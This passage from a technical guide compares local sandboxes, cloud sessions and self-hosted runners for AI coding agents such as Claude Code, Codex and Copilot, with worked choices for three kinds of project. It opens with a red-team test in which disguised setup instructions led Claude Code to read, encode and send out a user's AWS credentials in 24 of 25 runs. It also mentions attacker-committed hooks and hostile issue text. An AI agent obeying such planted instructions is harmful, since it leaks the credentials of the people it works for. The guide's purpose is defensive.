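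A test from February 2026 is better evidence for having such limits. A researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like ordinary setup instructions. One step was to read the AWS credentials file, encode it and send it to an outside address. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Defences in the model are designed to catch instructions that conflict with what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instructions.

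In the running example, the same prompt would probably cause an unrestricted agent to upload the administrator's profile. A local sandbox can prevent this by hiding the file from the agent or blocking the upload. In a cloud session, the agent can't upload the file because it isn't on the remote machine.

### The running case in three arrangements

Each cell below compares exposure with that of an unrestricted local agent, shown in the first column. The second column applies if the developer has blocked the home directory, put the whole agent inside the sandbox and written a short allowlist. The third applies to a session on one repository, with no tunnel and no extra secrets.

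| | Local agent without a sandbox | Local agent with files and network restricted | Cloud session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local credentials | Unchanged: the agent can use the SSH key and the AWS profile | Reduced: rules block them, if the rules are complete | Removed: nobody put them on the machine |
| Local services | Unchanged: the customer database and internal servers are open | Reduced: blocked until the developer allows one | Removed: the machine has no route to them |
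| Other repositories | Unchanged: the SSH key opens 40 | Reduced: the key and neighbouring folders are blocked | Reduced: the vendor has access to 12, and the session should reach only 1 |
| The task's own code | Unchanged: the agent has to read and edit it | Unchanged: same reason | Unchanged: same reason |
| Outgoing traffic | Unchanged: any host | Reduced: allowlist only | Reduced by default in Codex, Copilot and Claude; unchanged in Jules, and in Cursor until the customer restricts it |
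| Harmful changes | Unchanged: the agent can alter any of the developer's files | Reduced: project only, but on a computer where the developer may run the code | Reduced: a branch that someone can review before running it |
| Vendor exposure | Unchanged: the vendor receives what the agent reads | Unchanged: same reason | Added: the vendor also holds the repository, a token and saved sessions |

#### The argument for a remote machine

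Willison tried Claude's cloud version before its release. InfoQ's *Anthropic Adds Sandboxing and Web Access to Claude Code* quotes him describing it as Claude Code running in Anthropic's container with permission checks skipped. Skipping those checks without a sandbox would be reckless on the laptop in the running case. It is much easier to accept on a machine that has none of the developer's credentials, and the first two rows of the table support this.

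Anthropic adds that a dedicated virtual machine gives the strongest separation of the options it compares, and that a cloud session provides such a machine with no work by the customer. This is also right as far as the laptop is concerned, but the row for the task's own code doesn't change, so a company mainly worried about that code leaking gains little from the move.

Cleanup is also easier on a disposable machine. After an unattended local run, Anthropic tells users to review every path they left writable and, on Linux, anything else the session created. A developer can simply delete a suspicious cloud session, although a shared cache or snapshot may need rebuilding too.

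#### The argument for hardening the laptop

OpenAI deploys Codex among its own staff with centrally managed settings, restricted execution, network policies and logs of what the agent did. It wants everyday actions to run without interruption and riskier ones to stop for review. A company that follows this approach doesn't have to give the vendor a full copy of the repository or a token for its GitHub account, which are the additions in the last row of the table.

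With a local sandbox, the company also keeps control of the software. Anthropic notes that a customer can inspect a locally installed tool and keep it at one version, whereas a remote tool can change after the customer approves it. Anthropic was writing about the tools that agents use, but the argument applies equally to session machines, because the vendor can change their settings overnight.

Local isolation is also easier to monitor than a remote machine, if it isn't too strong. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which checks laptops for signs of an attack. This software can normally monitor a process in an ordinary local sandbox, but Anthropic found that it can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. It can't monitor activity in a vendor's data centre either.

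Local hardening is weakest where developers need private services. Exceptions in the sandbox can keep a database or a test server usable, but each one restores part of the table's first column. makandra's configuration, for example, leaves Unix sockets open. According to *Claude Code Sandbox* (Emanuel, 2026), Claude can't run the company's tests in the sandbox without them, and the Linux helper program has to open all of them or none. Emanuel considers the risk acceptable, but on a laptop with Docker this exception would undo the protections in the first three rows of the table.

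Malicious code can also run before a sandbox is active. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a project's code run before the developer had agreed to trust its folder. In one, opening a cloned repository to review a pull request ran a hook that an attacker had committed. Anthropic fixed all three. A similar flaw in a cloud session would have exposed only that session.

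For the bug fix in the running case, the cloud session is the better choice if the company will let the vendor store this one repository. It handles the first two rows correctly without needing a complete blocklist.

#### Using a sandbox after a cloud session

The developer can also use both. The agent writes the fix in the cloud, and the developer tests it in the laptop's sandbox. Anthropic's runtime works with any program, so `srt npm test` runs the test suite under the same limits as the agent. Codex has a similar command, `codex sandbox`, which takes the operating system and the command to run. The developer still has to block reads of the home directory first, or the tests can read the SSH key.

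### Practical costs

For Claude's cloud sessions, Anthropic gave these approximate limits on 22 November 2026:

- **Machine size.** Each machine has 4 virtual processors, 16 GB of memory and 30 GB of disk. Large builds may run out of memory.
- **Setup time.** Anthropic saves the result of the setup script only if it finishes within about five minutes. A project that needs eight minutes of installation repeats it in every session.
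- **Long commands.** Claude waits 2 minutes for a command by default and can ask for up to 10. A longer command normally moves to the background, where it can run for another 30 minutes.
- **Operating system.** The machine runs Ubuntu 24.04 on x86 processors. A project that needs macOS or Windows can't run there, and libraries compiled for a newer Mac's processor won't work.

A company can't replace the base image. Anthropic preinstalls common languages but not, for example, Microsoft's .NET tools. The machine also lacks any internal compiler installed only on the developer's computer. Developers can't open a shell on the machine to investigate problems, so they have to ask Claude to run each command. Anthropic doesn't charge separately for the machine, but sessions count toward the plan's usage limits.

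Where a repository is hosted can rule out a cloud session. As of 29 November 2026, Anthropic can clone repositories and create pull requests only on GitHub. Team and Enterprise customers can also use GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run themselves. A developer can upload a GitLab or Bitbucket repository as a bundle, but the session can't push its work back to either host.

Copilot is more flexible about hardware, since GitHub lets customers choose larger runners or Windows.

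A local sandbox runs on the developer's existing computer, with its installed tools and with code from any host. Anthropic rates the setup effort for its built-in sandbox as minimal on macOS and low on Linux. But `docker` and the file-watching program `watchman` don't work inside it, and recent Ubuntu versions need an extra security profile before the sandbox will start. Writing and maintaining a complete set of read restrictions for every developer takes longer than dealing with either of these problems.

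### Session machines that the customer runs

A self-hosted environment suits customers who like cloud sessions but need their own network or tools. As of 6 November 2026, Anthropic offered this option as a public beta on Team and Enterprise plans. A session works as follows:

1. The company installs a program called a runner on its own servers. The runner regularly asks Anthropic for work.
2. A developer starts a session and selects the company's environment, and Anthropic puts the session in a queue.
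3. The runner claims the session and clones the repository with credentials that the company has configured.
4. Claude Code runs on the company's server. It can use internal databases and registries, and it sends the conversation to Anthropic over outgoing connections. Anthropic never connects into the company's network.

The repository's files, build results and secrets stay on the company's machines. Prompts, answers and command results, including any code the model reads, go to Anthropic, which stores the transcript. A company can send model requests to its own account at Amazon or Google, but Anthropic still receives the conversation because it runs the control service.

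#### What the customer has to secure

A company that hosts the agent's machines itself becomes responsible for most of the protection that the vendor would otherwise provide. Anthropic recommends a fresh container or virtual machine for each session, with no broad credentials in its image. It also tells customers to block all outgoing traffic except to approved hosts, because Anthropic can't enforce that from outside.

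The company is also responsible for git credentials. It can use Anthropic's git proxy instead, but only for repositories on github.com. Network secrets aren't available in self-hosted environments.

An agent running on a rented cloud server could obtain whatever access the customer has given that server. A server rented from Amazon, for instance, can usually get credentials for its own cloud account by contacting a special internal address, `169.254.169.254`. Ordinary network rules may not cover that address, so Anthropic tells customers to block it inside the session's container.

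Any member of an organization can start a session in any of its self-hosted environments, and Anthropic offers no setting that limits an environment to one team. It advises customers to put on these machines only data and credentials that everyone who can start a session may read. If the organization connects an environment to Claude's Slack integration, people without a Claude account may also be able to start sessions.

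Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* strongly recommends Anthropic-hosted machines for most enterprises and advises the others to assign engineers to setup and maintenance. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that advice, but Classmethod's *Claude Code Self-Hosted Environment Feature Arrives*, which describes a trial on an Amazon server, reaches the same conclusion.

#### Self-hosted runners for Copilot

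GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports self-hosted runners* (2025) announced a similar option on 28 October, mainly to let the agent use internal packages. At first, the runner had to be set in a setup file for each repository. GitHub's *Organization runner controls for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced in April that administrators can set one default for the whole organization and lock it, so that no repository's sessions can be moved back to GitHub's machines.

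Copilot's firewall doesn't work on self-hosted runners. RunsOn, which sells software for running them, tells customers to turn the firewall off because the agent can't start otherwise. A company that moves Copilot in-house for security could have fewer network restrictions than before, unless it sets its own. Those restrictions must still let the agent contact GitHub's Copilot service, so prompts and code continue to leave the company.

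### Three worked choices

#### An open-source library

A volunteer maintains a small Python library on GitHub. Its tests need no passwords, and strangers file most of the issues. The volunteer's laptop holds a token that can publish new versions of the library.

A cloud session suits this project well. The code is already public, so the vendor's copy adds little exposure, and the library is small enough to fit easily within the machine's limits. Hostile text in an issue is a serious concern, but the session has no publishing token to steal.

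The maintainer should attach only this repository to the session and protect the `main` branch. A harmful change that gets through review would reach everyone who installs the library, so they should read the whole diff and run the tests in another cloud session. If the library were on GitLab, a local container or virtual machine without the publishing token would be more practical, because a cloud session couldn't push its work back.

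#### A private service that needs an internal database

A company's order service has become slow, and the engineers suspect one database query. They can't reproduce the problem with made-up records because it depends on the size and distribution of the real data.

If one engineer needs to investigate once, a virtual machine on that engineer's laptop is probably the simplest option. Docker Sandboxes, a free Docker product, creates a small virtual machine with its own copy of Docker. The company's network rules should let the virtual machine contact only this database, and the database account should be able to read only the relevant tables. Files in the engineer's home directory stay outside the virtual machine.

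If the team does this every week, a self-hosted environment is worth the maintenance. The company can put the runners in a part of its network that can reach the order database and little else. Any member of the organization can start a session there, so a shared database password on the runner would let all of them read the orders. The company should instead issue a short-lived password for each session after checking who started it.

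In either case, query results are sent to the model provider as part of the conversation. The tables that the agent can read should therefore not contain customer names or addresses, even if the database stays on site.

#### A regulated codebase

A bank has a zero-retention agreement with Anthropic and doesn't allow outside companies to store its source code. The agreement rules out Anthropic's cloud sessions. It also rules out self-hosted environments, because Anthropic would still have to store the transcripts.

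The bank can still keep the agent off staff laptops by running the ordinary command-line version of Claude Code in a virtual machine on its own servers, with one repository and no employee's personal credentials. This setup gives the bank the first two benefits of a cloud session without Anthropic's session service. Because the bank controls the virtual machine, it can also install its usual monitoring software there.

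Anthropic rates this setup as high-effort, and the bank has to build its own way to start sessions and return code. The bank also needs device-management software to stop developers from running Claude Code elsewhere. The built-in sandbox is the only isolation that Claude Code can enforce through its own managed settings. Even when the sandbox is enforced, users can reopen files that it blocks, according to the University of Vermont, so the bank should also turn on the setting that accepts only the administrator's exceptions.

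The model still has to receive the code it works on. The bank can send its requests to Anthropic under the zero-retention terms, after checking that they cover the chosen model, or use its own account at a cloud provider. If its regulator forbids sending source code to any outside company, it would need an agent whose model runs on the bank's own hardware.
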